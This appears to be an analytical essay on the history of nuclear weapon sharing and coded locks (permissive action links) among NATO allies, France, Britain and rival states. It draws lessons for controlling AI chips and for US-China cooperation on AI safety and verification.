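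The agreement between Rusk and Gromyko comes close to what American officials claim, even if neither side wrote down every detail. Moscow probably knew those details, since the *New York Times* had described NATO's arrangements in 1965. It also had a reason to stay quiet, because it kept nuclear weapons in Eastern Europe. But its own practice was more restrictive than NATO's. Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany had no access to the storage sites on their territory, and there is no proof that the Soviet Union ever handed over a warhead.

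The American argument that nuclear sharing complies with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is stronger for peacetime than for war. In peacetime, an ally has neither custody of a bomb nor the code to unlock it, so it can hardly be said to control the bomb, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty knowing of the arrangement. The wartime argument depends on an exception that does not appear in the treaty's text. Permissive action links support only the peacetime argument, because Americans would already have unlocked the bomb by the time an allied pilot took off.

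Russia's objection is also less convincing because Russia has announced that it placed nuclear weapons in Belarus. This doesn't settle the legal question, which many other states have raised, but it suggests that the objection is at least partly political.

### What came from the lock and what came from the alliance

Dependence on the United States probably did most to make the first deployments possible, because it gave exposed governments a reason to accept American terms. The desire for status and a voice in planning better explains what Italy and West Germany asked for later. American pressure mattered most in West Germany, where it limited the alternatives, but there is little evidence that it led other countries to host weapons. The money saved by not building a national bomb explains least, since most hosts had shown no interest in building one. The cost of joining seems to matter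 more. The United States removed its bombs from Greece in 2001, after some forty years. The reason is unknown, but Degtyarev and Semenov suggest it may have been the price of suitable aircraft. Greece kept its place in NATO and on the Nuclear Planning Group.

Host countries gained protection from the American commitment to fight, a say in nuclear decisions through consent agreements and committees, and status from the mission and the committee seats that came with it. None of these main benefits came from the lock. Without them, a host would have had little more than another country's weapon on its soil, which an enemy would have reason to attack. A company or country offered a locked AI chip might reasonably ask what other benefits come with it.

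The lock helped allies indirectly. It made Washington more willing to resume deployments, which benefited hosts that wanted the weapons. It gave some protection against a coup or a rogue unit, which would have endangered the host as well as the United States. It also made it harder for one ally to use the weapons against another, and may have reassured neighbours who feared a German nuclear force. These benefits went partly to people outside the host government, which may be why its leaders seldom mentioned them.

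Allies had to trust the United States, because the lock could not guarantee that an American president would give permission when they needed it. Hughes found in 1966 that Europeans still doubted whether a president would risk American cities for theirs, despite repeated assurances. A locked bomb loses most of its value to a host that no longer believes those assurances, but a bomb the host controlled itself would not.

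It is unclear how far renewed doubts in 2025 and 2026 have changed opinion inside host governments. Britain's decision to join the mission and the reported talks about new host countries suggest a move towards more nuclear sharing. But governments may seek more American weapons because they trust the United States, or because they fear it will leave and want to tie it more closely to Europe. Strauss seems to have had the second motive in 1962, when he asked for a guarantee that the warheads would stay.

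## Why France refused and Britain kept weapons of its own

Most of the allies that accepted American warheads did not expect to have a bomb of their own. France did, and Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in June 1958, would not host American weapons that he did not control. Britain, which already had a bomb, accepted American custody of the Thor warheads and later bought American missiles that it could fire without American consent.

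### The talks of July 1958

John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, met de Gaulle in Paris on 5 July 1958. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1958), he offered to train French forces with nuclear weapons and to help adapt French equipment to deliver them. He was also willing to explore an arrangement for NATO to use its nuclear weapons immediately in a major attack, without waiting for a political decision in Washington. Dulles admitted his government had not worked out the details. He hoped a reliable NATO system would spare other allies the expense of building their own bombs, but he accepted that France would decide for itself.

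De Gaulle replied that France would explode an atomic device within months, but might need 25 years to build a significant force. He did not reject American weapons, which would save France money, but he said the proposal "had little interest" if the order to use them had to come from the United States or NATO's supreme commander. In that case, he said, France would bear the danger of having the weapons on its soil without a role in their use. He wanted France to control the custody and use of every nuclear weapon in the country, including those for American forces, with the United States taking part, which would have reversed the two governments' usual roles.

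That evening Matthew Looram, a State Department official, checked the point with Louis Joxe, the senior official at the French foreign ministry. Joxe preferred the phrase "primary responsibility". Looram recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that he told Joxe American law would make it impossible to store any nuclear weapons in France on those terms. Joxe understood, but thought the problem could probably be solved if de Gaulle felt France was playing a significant role in world strategy.

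An amendment to American law on 2 July allowed the United States to transfer nuclear materials, though not complete weapons, to allies that had already made substantial progress towards a bomb. Britain signed an agreement under it on 3 July, two days before Dulles met de Gaulle. The amendment rewarded allies for developing weapons by themselves, which gave France another reason to do so.

### The September memorandum and the departure of the aircraft

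On 17 September de Gaulle asked for much more. In *Lettre et mémorandum du général de Gaulle au général Eisenhower* (1958), he argued that the allies shared the risks of war without sharing the decisions. He proposed a new organization in which France, the United States and Britain would decide together on political questions affecting world security. They would also draw up strategic plans, including for the use of nuclear weapons, and carry them out if necessary. He wrote that France would not develop its part in NATO any further until this organization existed.

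The French memorandum asked for a voice in the use of the whole American arsenal, anywhere in the world, and a French key to the weapons in France would have covered only a small part of it. *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower* (1959) described the United States as "unwilling or unable to meet fully these requests", although it had held three-way discussions in Washington.

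France then began to withdraw cooperation. In March 1959 it took its Mediterranean fleet out of NATO's command, and in June it refused to store foreign nuclear weapons. The refusal left American fighter-bombers at French bases without the bombs they needed for their wartime mission. On 11 June General Norstad told NATO's council that he would move nine squadrons elsewhere, about 200 aircraft according to CVCE's *France and NATO* (1997).

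The French representative answered that his government would grant storage rights only when it was satisfied with its part in worldwide strategic planning, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Speaking to Dulles a year earlier, de Gaulle had instead demanded control of the weapons themselves. France may have wanted both, but the change suggests that it was now using storage rights to bargain, much as Joxe had hinted.

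France was in a poor bargaining position because Norstad had other places to put the aircraft. By the time of a June meeting, described in another U.S. State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, 36 of them were already on alert in Germany and 18 more were about to follow. The permanent move would take about six months and bring nine more squadrons to Britain. Robert Murphy, a senior State Department official, remarked that French real estate was "not always indispensable". Norstad did not expect the move to change de Gaulle's mind. He said he had full support in the French government up to de Gaulle, where he met "a complete road block".

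### Would one ally risk its cities for another?

The first of de Gaulle's two objections to relying on the United States was that France might have no say in the decision to start a nuclear war. He told President Eisenhower in September 1959 that such a war could crush France before it had expressed a view, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1959). Eisenhower promised that the United States would consult its allies before starting a nuclear war, unless it had to defend against a complete surprise attack. He also offered de Gaulle the special communications equipment he had already given to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan.

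The second part was about being abandoned. In his November *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower*, de Gaulle wrote that he did not doubt the current American government, but that a nuclear force would take a long time to build and nobody could know what American policy would be by then. The United States had entered the First World War only in 1917, and the Second only after Germany had occupied France for eighteen months.

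France exploded its first atomic bomb at Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, on 13 February 1960. That spring the United States and Britain repeatedly refused to help it develop warheads.

De Gaulle gave President Kennedy the fullest version of his argument in Paris in 1961. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, it could threaten to use them for Europe at little risk to itself. Now each superpower could destroy the other, so a president would find it extremely difficult to decide to use them. De Gaulle believed the United States would do so only if it felt its own territory was directly threatened. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), he added that the same was true of the Soviet Union and would be true of France. Popular accounts reduce this argument to the question of whether a president would trade New York for Paris.

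Kennedy answered that losing Europe's people and industry would mean certain defeat for the United States, so defending one was the same as defending the other. American troops were in Europe partly to ensure that any attack on the allies would automatically be an attack on the United States. He also asked why Germany should trust a French guarantee if France could not trust an American one. De Gaulle replied that the Rhine was much narrower than the Atlantic.

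Kennedy's question exposed a weakness in any French claim to protect other countries. It was a much weaker argument against a French bomb meant to protect France itself, since de Gaulle had already said that states would use nuclear weapons for themselves. Robert McNamara gave the American reply to that narrower case in a June 1962 speech, calling small independent nuclear forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility". He also wanted to control a nuclear war step by step, which would be much harder if several allies could fire on their own.

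The two presidents also disagreed about what tighter control meant. De Gaulle had heard that the United States intended to raise the threshold for using nuclear weapons, and concluded that it might not use them in some wars. Kennedy said the purpose was to control the weapons better, because they were so widely dispersed that some American battalions had them. He feared that a local clash over Berlin might otherwise turn nuclear. A year later he ordered the coded locks, which served the same purpose.

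Kennedy promised to consult France before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, unless an attack was so imminent that American survival was at stake. He did not commit to accepting France's answer. A second U.S. State Department record of the visit shows that Eisenhower had given Britain the same assurance.

### The Polaris offers

Britain had counted on buying Skybolt, an American missile that its bombers could launch from a distance, until the United States cancelled the project in late 1962. Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau that December and persuaded him to sell Polaris, a missile launched from submarines. Britain would build the submarines and warheads and assign the force to NATO, but could withdraw it when its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake.

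Unlike Thor, Polaris came with no American key or code, so the United States could not physically stop a British launch. Britain still depended on the United States for missiles and technical support, but cutting these off would have weakened the British force over months or years, too slowly to prevent a launch in a crisis.

Kennedy made de Gaulle a similar offer, which de Gaulle turned down at a press conference on 14 January 1963. The offer was worth much less to France because, as he pointed out, the country had neither submarines to carry the missiles nor warheads that would fit them. He also rejected the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of jointly owned missiles. According to CVCE, he wanted to keep France's strategic independence and would not give up the right to decide when to use nuclear weapons.

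The option to withdraw forces in an emergency satisfied Macmillan but not de Gaulle. To use it, France would have had to take its missiles back from an allied command in the middle of a nuclear crisis, when communications might already have failed. Macmillan had a more immediate problem, since Britain had no obvious replacement for its bombers without Polaris.

### French units with American warheads

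Yet de Gaulle's government accepted American custody for French forces in West Germany. In the summer of 1959, just as the American squadrons were leaving France, the United States offered battalions of Honest John rockets, for use against ground forces, and Nike anti-aircraft missiles. The conditions, reported by Herter, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Herter to President Eisenhower*, were that:

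- the units would stay in Germany and under NATO assignment;
- their warheads would come from the American-held stockpile there;
- France would let the United States recover the equipment if it stopped using it in this way.

France accepted in October 1959 and signed a stockpile agreement on 6 September 1960. Herter told Eisenhower that the French apparently saw no contradiction, because they had claimed control only over weapons on French soil. He suggested that France also accepted because it did not want to lose missiles it had expected for some time, and because West German forces already had access to American warheads.

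The evidence of American warheads is clearest for the Honest John units. One French artillery regiment at Trier had a battery of the rockets, and an American missile detachment was apparently stationed in the same town. The agreement made nuclear warheads possible for the Nike units, but France's possession of the missiles does not prove that warheads arrived. Some aviation histories also report that French F-100 fighter-bombers in Germany had American nuclear bombs. Kennedy's order of June 1962 covered all weapons for NATO forces, so any warheads for French units should have received the coded locks too.

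In March 1966 de Gaulle told President Johnson that France would leave NATO's integrated command. In May, American officials announced that French forces would lose access to American warheads once they left their NATO assignment, according to The Press' *Nuclear Weapons* (1966). The United States removed the warheads for the French artillery at the end of June, according to Theatrum Belli's *Le nucléaire dans l'armée de terre*. France kept the launchers, but its army had no nuclear missile of its own until the Pluton entered service in 1974. American custody had worked as intended, though France did not resist the removal.

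France kept some American nuclear support. In August 1967 its chief of staff, General Charles Ailleret, reached an agreement with Lemnitzer, by then NATO's supreme commander in Europe. According to CVCE, the agreement provided American nuclear support for French forces in Germany if a nuclear war broke out.

### Secret American help in the 1970s

President Nixon ended the policy of refusing to help the French nuclear programme. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* says the assistance stayed secret until 1989. That year Richard Ullman, a Princeton political scientist, published an article based on interviews with more than 100 former officials. He disputed the beliefs that the French force was entirely homegrown and that only Britain had received direct American help.

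Ullman described a method called negative guidance, in which French scientists explained their plans and American scientists indicated whether the French were on the wrong track. This let the Americans help without handing over their designs, which the law restricted. It probably saved France time and money on mistakes, but it worked only because the French programme was advanced enough for its scientists to ask good questions.

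The cooperation officially covered weapon safety. The U.S. State Department's *France, 1973–1976* lists two of Nixon's directives, one on military cooperation with France and another on "Cooperation with France on Nuclear Safety". In this field "safety" concerns accidents, so the second title is not evidence that the United States shared its locks. Some later accounts say the United States also helped with permissive action links, by the same indirect method. This is plausible, but the evidence is much weaker than for the help with safety.

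Either way, the United States would not have gained control over French weapons. A lock on a French bomb, with a code held by the French, protects the French president against disobedient officers or thieves but gives Washington no veto. De Gaulle had objected to foreign control, and his successors could accept American ideas about locks without submitting to it.

### Britain's weapons without coded locks

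Britain never fitted permissive action links to its own weapons. In November 2007 the BBC's *Newsnight* reported that RAF crews had armed the WE.177, a British nuclear bomb, with a key like a bicycle lock's. They set the size of the explosion with an Allen key and needed no code. The RAF kept these bombs until 1998.

In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, urged Defence Secretary Denis Healey to install the stronger American type of lock, according to documents that *Newsnight* found in the National Archives. He thought ministers needed "ironclad" control of any weapons they deployed. The Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious to suggest" that senior officers might defy clear orders in difficult circumstances.

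The Ministry of Defence relied on discipline and procedure. Officers on a British missile submarine use codes kept on board to confirm that the prime minister's order is genuine, but the missiles can be fired without the codes. Firing requires separate actions by the captain and the weapons engineer officer. If an attack has destroyed the government, the captain opens a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister.

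The ministry's argument is strongest in this last case. The risk that a code would not reach a submerged submarine was long an argument against locks on American submarines too. The United States eventually added a coded control anyway, while Britain still trusts the crew. Britain normally has only one submarine on patrol, so it would have no nuclear response if a code failed to arrive.

The argument does not work for the RAF's bombs. They were kept at air bases, which headquarters could telephone, and where a thief or a mutinous unit could have reached them much more easily than a missile in a submerged submarine. The Navy's appeal to the character of senior officers also failed to address Zuckerman's concern, since junior officers and outsiders might also misuse a bomb. Guards and the two-person rule gave some protection but would not have kept a stolen bomb from working.

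The RAF's nuclear bombs in Germany show how much a weapon's locks depended on who owned it. Until the early 1970s, RAF Canberra bombers there carried American bombs, which came under Kennedy's order for coded locks and needed an American code. The aircraft that replaced them, sometimes at the same bases, carried Britain's own WE.177, which needed no code.

### An alternative, a doctrine or domestic politics

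| Weapon | Offered to | Who would hold the warhead | Could Washington block a launch? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs for American aircraft in France | France | United States | Yes | Refused, 1959 |
| Honest John for French units in Germany | France | United States | Yes | Accepted, 1960; warheads removed, 1966 |
| Thor | Britain | United States | Yes | Accepted, 1958 |
| Polaris | Britain | Britain | No | Accepted, 1962 |
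| Polaris | France | France, once it had a suitable warhead | No | Refused, 1963 |

France's own weapons program explains much of its refusal. It was already working on a bomb when de Gaulle took office, and the previous government had ordered a test for early 1960. France accepted American custody where it had no weapons of its own, as with battlefield missiles in Germany. But Britain had a more advanced program and still accepted Thor missiles, while Norway refused American weapons without any prospect of a bomb. Having an alternative made refusal easier but did not guarantee it. Domestic chips might similarly make it easier for a government to refuse foreign chips with locks.

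The doctrine that no ally would risk its own cities for another explains France's refusal of Polaris better than it explains French policy as a whole. By that reasoning, American warheads for French troops in Germany were unreliable too, yet France accepted them and arranged for American nuclear support again in 1967. De Gaulle seems to have held a narrower principle, that France could use American help at the front but had to control any nuclear weapon on its own soil and the final decision on its own survival.

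De Gaulle connected that principle to domestic politics. In April 1961 several French generals in Algeria rebelled against his policy there. A few weeks later he told Kennedy that they had disobeyed partly because NATO's integrated command had left them unaccustomed to answering to their own government. He said the French would not obey a state unless they felt it was responsible for their defence. During the revolt France exploded its fourth atomic device in the Sahara, and historians disagree about whether the government hurried the test to keep the device from the rebels.

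This explanation accounts for Norstad's road block. If officials below de Gaulle were willing to cooperate, his own view of the French state probably decided the matter. But Norstad wanted to keep his bases and may have exaggerated how many Frenchmen agreed with him. De Gaulle may also have overstated NATO's part in a revolt that was mainly about Algeria. In conference proceedings from the French atomic energy commission, CEA (2026), the historian Frédéric Turpin finds that the nuclear force concentrated decisions within France in political hands to an unprecedented degree.

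The most convincing account combines the three explanations. Its bomb programme meant France could refuse without losing too much, and de Gaulle's beliefs about the state led him to do so. Britain's leaders also wanted a force they could use alone, but they were content to buy much of it from the United States. Washington had offered them better terms, first in the 1958 law and then at Nassau, because Britain's weapons programme was more advanced.

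### What France offered its neighbours in 2025 and 2026

French presidents have said for some years that France's nuclear weapons help to protect Europe, which puts France on the other side of Kennedy's question. *Les Défis de la Dimension Européenne* recounts that François Hollande said in 2015 that France's vital interests could not be limited to its own territory, and that Emmanuel Macron repeated the idea in 2020. Doubts about American protection made the idea more urgent in 2025. That March, Macron opened a debate on extending French deterrence to European allies, and in May he said he was ready to discuss placing French aircraft with nuclear weapons in other countries.

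Britain and France agreed in the Northwood Declaration of July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces while keeping them independent, and that any extreme threat to Europe would bring a response from both. The declaration did not give either country dual-key control over the other's weapons.

In 2026 Macron announced *dissuasion avancée*, or forward deterrence, which would eventually allow France to send nuclear-capable Rafale fighters from its strategic air force to allied countries when circumstances required. *La France crée une nouvelle réalité nucléaire européenne*, an article in the religious magazine La Trompette, reports that he named Germany, Poland and Greece among the interested governments. France alone would decide whether to use the weapons.

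France's arrangement with Germany was the most detailed. The two governments agreed to set up a high-level steering group on how to combine French nuclear weapons with conventional forces and missile defence. La Trompette's *La France annonce des exercices conjoints nucléaires avec l'Allemagne* reports that German forces were to join French nuclear exercises in 2026 in a conventional role.

These offers give allies less physical control than NATO's arrangements do, because the host's pilots would have no part in delivering the weapons. A host could refuse to let the Rafales land or take off, but France could move them to another base or fire from its submarines.

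The offers also do not remove Germany's old doubt about the French bomb. The historian Badalassi quotes the West German chancellor Konrad Adenauer telling the French ambassador, when France was building its first nuclear force, that he wondered whom the bomb was meant for. Germany would now sit in a steering group and take part in exercises, much as it gained a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group in 1967, but it would still have to believe that a French president would risk the destruction of Paris to defend Berlin. French aircraft based in Germany might make that easier to believe, because an attack on Germany could then kill French airmen as well. Kennedy made the same argument about American troops.

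## What happened when the United States considered giving the locks to rivals

The United States also had reason to care how well its rivals controlled their weapons. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war that neither government wanted, and someone who stole a Pakistani bomb might have used it against an American city. American officials therefore considered at various times helping the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia secure their warheads.

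Each of these countries would have kept the codes to its own weapons. A rival that took American advice would therefore have gained a safety technology without giving Washington any power over its arsenal, whereas NATO's host allies accepted locks that only Americans could open.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared the four cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), using archives and 20 interviews. He argues that the United States shared its technology in some cases and withheld it in others depending on how complex the technology was and how strong the contact was between the two countries' engineers. Rivals can share a simple technology with little contact, but sharing a complex one requires people who already know and trust each other.

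### An idea that fitted into a speech

In December 1962, six months after Kennedy ordered the locks, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them in a public speech in Michigan. The basic idea of a coded switch takes only a few sentences to explain. A Soviet engineer who read them could judge whether the idea was sound and design his own switch without American parts, while learning almost nothing about how American warheads worked.

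Ding dates the disclosure to 1961–63. Other accounts say the United States first approached the Soviets in 1971 and that the Soviets were not interested. The dates may refer to different events, a public description of the principle in 1962 and a private offer of design details in 1971. In September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement in which each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use. The offer of help with locks may have been connected to that agreement, though this is only a guess.

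Accounts also conflict about what the Soviets adopted. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote that they never had PALs and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that early Soviet weapons had no blocking devices similar to PALs and that such devices came "much later".

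In 1962 the Soviet Union needed coded locks less than the United States did. According to Podvig, it did not keep bombers on alert with nuclear weapons aboard, and it kept its early missiles on duty without warheads. A separate branch of the defence ministry stored the warheads, so a missile crew acting alone would have had no warhead to launch. That branch would have delivered them only on an order from the high command that carried codes the units could check. The main exception was at sea, where ships' crews took custody of their nuclear torpedoes and missiles.

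This changed in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union put missiles in silos with their warheads attached. Soviet engineers designed a command system meant to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In peacetime the missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order. The national leadership first had to send a preliminary command, which connected the channels that would carry the order. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book that Podvig edited, the launch order would include release codes for the missiles, submarines and bombers.

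The chapter also says that the Soviet leader could not launch a first strike alone. The system would pass on a launch order only after a signal that a missile attack was under way. To strike first, the leader and the defence minister would have had to order officers to generate that signal by hand. But very little about the Soviet system is public, and the chapter draws heavily on Blair's research.

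The Soviet Union eventually used codes to control its weapons, but there is no clear evidence that it got the idea from the Americans. Podvig traces the command system to a study that the Soviet government ordered to settle a dispute between missile designers. The 1962 disclosure is good evidence that a state can offer a rival a useful idea without giving up much, but much weaker evidence that the rival will use it.

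### Why a modern lock is harder to share

By the 1990s the most advanced American locks were part of the weapon's design. An engineer fitting one had to know where the arming circuits ran, which parts an intruder could reach, and whether the lock would make an accident more likely. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. John Kane had relied on such knowledge when he picked Sandia's first coded switch.

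American engineers would have had to learn how the other country's warhead worked to supply a finished lock. Advising its designers instead might still have revealed something about American warheads, or about how to defeat American locks. These secrets concerned weapons that the two countries aimed at each other or at each other's friends.

Chinese specialists reportedly asked for help with PALs in the early 1990s. The Clinton administration refused because it thought helping would reveal too much about American weapon design. Weapons scientists from the two countries did meet from 1994 to 1999 in an arms control exchange that covered subjects such as guarding nuclear material. The exchange ended after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

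Ding considers the contact between American and Chinese weapons engineers too weak for a transfer. Other scientific contact was much older. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes cooperation that began after the political opening of the early 1970s and soon extended to nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security. Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, recalls that China was eager to learn. His account is compatible with Ding's, because physicists who discuss reactors do not necessarily know each other well enough to discuss the inside of a bomb.

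Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists or disloyal officers might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. The United States gave Pakistan equipment and training for guarding its nuclear sites, but did not transfer its advanced locks. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American policymakers feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it could control them better. Pakistan was thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles, which was already a strong safeguard, and the danger might have increased if locks had made its generals willing to put the two together.

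Pakistani officials, for their part, feared that an American lock would contain a hidden off-switch. The fear was plausible because some American PALs accept codes that disable the weapon. A lock supplied by Washington might have had an undisclosed code of this kind. Pakistan would then have given the United States a veto over the use of its weapons while believing it was receiving a safety device.

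Pakistani engineers could not easily have checked a lock for anything its maker had hidden inside. They could have taken a simple switch apart, but the tamper response in an advanced lock would have stopped them just as it stops thieves. Pakistan could have avoided this problem by using only the general idea and building its own lock, and its officials have since said that they developed their own coded controls.

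### The exchange with Russia

Russian and American weapons scientists had worked together before the Soviet Union collapsed. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured the force of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare their methods. After 1991 the directors of the main weapons laboratories visited each other, and in December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Ding traces this cooperation until 2007, although another account gives 2005 as its end.

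The scientists worked on protecting warheads and nuclear material in storage, monitoring them, and checking that a warhead had been dismantled. They agreed on security rules in advance. They concentrated on general techniques and procedures so that neither side had to show the other its warhead designs. Theft was an urgent concern because the Russian state had little money to pay the people who guarded its weapons.

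Ding takes this case to show that rivals can share even complex nuclear security technology when their engineers have strong contacts. The comparison with China and Pakistan is imperfect, though, because the United States is not known to have given Russia a modern PAL. A sensor on a storage container can be complex, but engineers can attach it without altering the bomb, and Russian scientists could help design and examine it. The scientists may have succeeded partly because they avoided the kind of device that Washington refused to share with China.

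### Proliferation risk, law and politics

The obvious alternative to Ding's explanation is that the United States shared technology when it would not help the recipient build better weapons. The Soviet Union in 1962 and Russia in 1994 already had large arsenals of advanced weapons, so they had little to learn, while China and Pakistan had more. The table compares this explanation with Ding's and with the legal one.

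| Case | Technology | Contact between weapons engineers | Recipient's weapons close to American standard? | Recognized as a nuclear power by the NPT? | Did the United States share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple idea | Little | Broadly yes | Treaty did not exist | Yes |
| China, 1990–99 | Advanced lock | Limited | No | Yes | No |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Advanced lock | Little | No | No | No |
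| Russia, 1994–2007 | Advanced security methods | Strong | Broadly yes | Yes | Yes |

Proliferation risk and Ding's explanation both predict all four outcomes. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because a complex lock is more closely tied to the weapon, so sharing it reveals more about the weapon. An American official who refused to share one might have feared a leak or doubted that the engineers could work together. Only a record of his reasons can show which, so Ding's interviews and archives are better evidence than the pattern in the table.

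Legal limits best explain how the United States treated Pakistan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help any other state make or acquire nuclear weapons, and it does not recognize Pakistan as a nuclear power. Some American lawyers saw a lock as such help, although others might argue that a lock does not help a country make a bomb it already has. The treaty cannot explain why the United States treated China and Russia differently, since it recognizes both as nuclear powers. American secrecy laws restricted what officials could tell either country, but Congress had changed those laws for Britain in 1958 and could have done so again.

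Domestic politics helps explain why the United States treated China and Russia differently. Congress paid for much of the work to secure former Soviet weapons, whereas Chinese espionage was a scandal in Washington by 1999. However, the United States refused to share PALs with China years before that scandal. Anger over the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 could have contributed to the refusal.

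Contact between engineers may be a result of political will as well as a cause of cooperation. American and Soviet scientists could measure each other's explosions in 1988 only because their governments had agreed to it. A government that already wants to cooperate will let its scientists meet, and observers may then credit the meetings for a decision that politicians had largely made. People who spent years building such contacts may also overrate their importance in interviews.

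Four cases cannot settle this. An explanation unrelated to the outcomes, and equally likely to predict "shared" or "not shared" in each case, would still fit all four one time in 16. If someone tried five such explanations, the chance that at least one would fit all four is 1 − (15/16)⁵, or 28%. Ding's cases also include no refusal despite strong contact, which would have been the best test of whether contact is enough. The secret American help to French weapons scientists adds some support, but France was an ally rather than a rival.

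Ding's finding is most convincing as a claim about what a complex transfer requires. Engineers who have never met would struggle to fit a modern lock to a foreign weapon even if both presidents wanted them to. The four cases provide much less evidence on whether more meetings would have changed the American decisions on China and Pakistan.

### What AI researchers infer

Writers on AI policy use these cases to argue that the United States should help its rivals make AI safer, or at least prepare to. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the Soviet case as an example of a leading state sharing technology because sharing benefits that state too. They write that both sides recognized the benefits and that early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. The claim about the simplicity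 of early PALs is well founded, but it is doubtful that both sides recognized the benefits, given the reports that the Soviets were not interested.

RAND concludes that the United States should build contacts with Chinese AI specialists now because it may need them later. It argues that earlier engagement helped cooperation with the Soviet Union succeed, and that a lack of engagement impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan. This argument fits the Russian exchange of the 1990s much better than the 1962 disclosure, which required only a speech.

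AI safety research is also harder to separate from the dangerous technology than a lock is. RAND gives three examples of how help with safety could make a rival's AI more capable:

- Developers use human ratings to train a model to behave well, but the same method can train it to promote a government's ideology.
- A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can become material for training it to do so.
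- Research on how models work internally is meant to show whether they are safe, but has occasionally led to more efficient designs.

A better-controlled model may also be used in more dangerous ways, such as in military systems, much as a lock might have encouraged Pakistan to keep its weapons ready. RAND considers the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway, and answers that even a few months' lead could matter if progress becomes much faster. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some methods secret, but it also means that sharing helps most with methods a rival would take a long time to find.

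Bucknall and colleagues view verification more favourably, including methods for checking whether another country is keeping an agreement on AI. They judge verification and shared protocols relatively suitable for cooperation between rivals. They weigh the risks that joint work could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. Their example of the last is a hidden backdoor in technology that the two sides build together. Pakistan feared similar backdoors in American locks.

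A country can benefit from a lock on its own weapons even if nobody else knows about it, but a verification device is useful only if the other country believes its reports. In this important respect, PALs are a poor precedent for verification. A speech could explain how a chip might sign a record of its work, but it could not convince Chinese officials that an American chip keeps an accurate record, or American officials that a Chinese one does. Specialists from both countries would have to examine the design and try to cheat it. The Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues also cite, is a closer model because each side brought its own instruments and could compare the results.

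Publishing the design would help ease the fear of backdoors. The US government chose its main encryption standard, AES, through an open competition, and cryptographers from around the world tried to break the candidates. But a published chip design does not prove that the factory followed it, and a sealed enclosure makes the finished chip hard to inspect. The two countries could pick chips at random and cut them open, if the manufacturer accepted losing those chips and exposing its trade secrets.

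None of the four cases supports asking a rival to accept a chip lock that an American regulator controls. China would be in the position of a NATO host, but without the alliance that led the hosts to agree. The United States could instead share a method for locking chips and let China hold the keys to its own. Such locks might keep thieves or rogue researchers from using Chinese chips, as a PAL keeps a rogue officer from using a bomb. They would not stop the Chinese government from training any model it wanted, so a treaty that limited training would need more, such as verification or joint control.

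By Ding's measure, cooperation on AI depends partly on how well the right engineers know each other. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017, American researchers have also worked on AI safety with Chinese partners more often than with partners from any other foreign country. Nuclear weapons scientists never had such broad contacts. But university researchers who publish together may know little about the security of the most advanced models or chips, and companies and governments may forbid the people who do know from discussing it.

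Nuclear contacts between the two countries have continued at a lower level. From 2014 to 2020, a Stanford University centre worked with Chinese nuclear specialists on dangers including nuclear terrorism, according to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023). The two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), an American non-profit, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Such meetings can preserve relationships until governments want to use them, but they do not give anyone permission to share secrets.

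RAND suggests that talks on AI should focus on less technical subjects, such as managing risks and reporting incidents. It notes that China's AI regulations already require some incident reporting, so the United States could learn from them. These talks would reveal few secrets, but they might bring together officials and lawyers instead of the engineers whom Ding considers essential. If the two governments later wanted a verification device that both could trust, the engineers designing it might not have met before.

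## Who would hold the keys to AI chips, and who would accept them

Governments could divide control of AI chips in the same four ways that the United States and its NATO allies tried or considered for nuclear weapons. Washington alone held the codes to the bombs it locked, while Britain and the United States each held a key to the Thor missiles. Several governments would have owned the Multilateral Force (MLF) together, and France built weapons whose use no ally could block.

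### Four forms of control

A supplier's lock is the closest counterpart to a permissive action link. An American regulator would sign the licences that chips in a foreign data centre need to keep running, and could stop the owner from using them by withholding the next licence. The owner and its government would have no way to stop an American company from training a model on chips in the United States.

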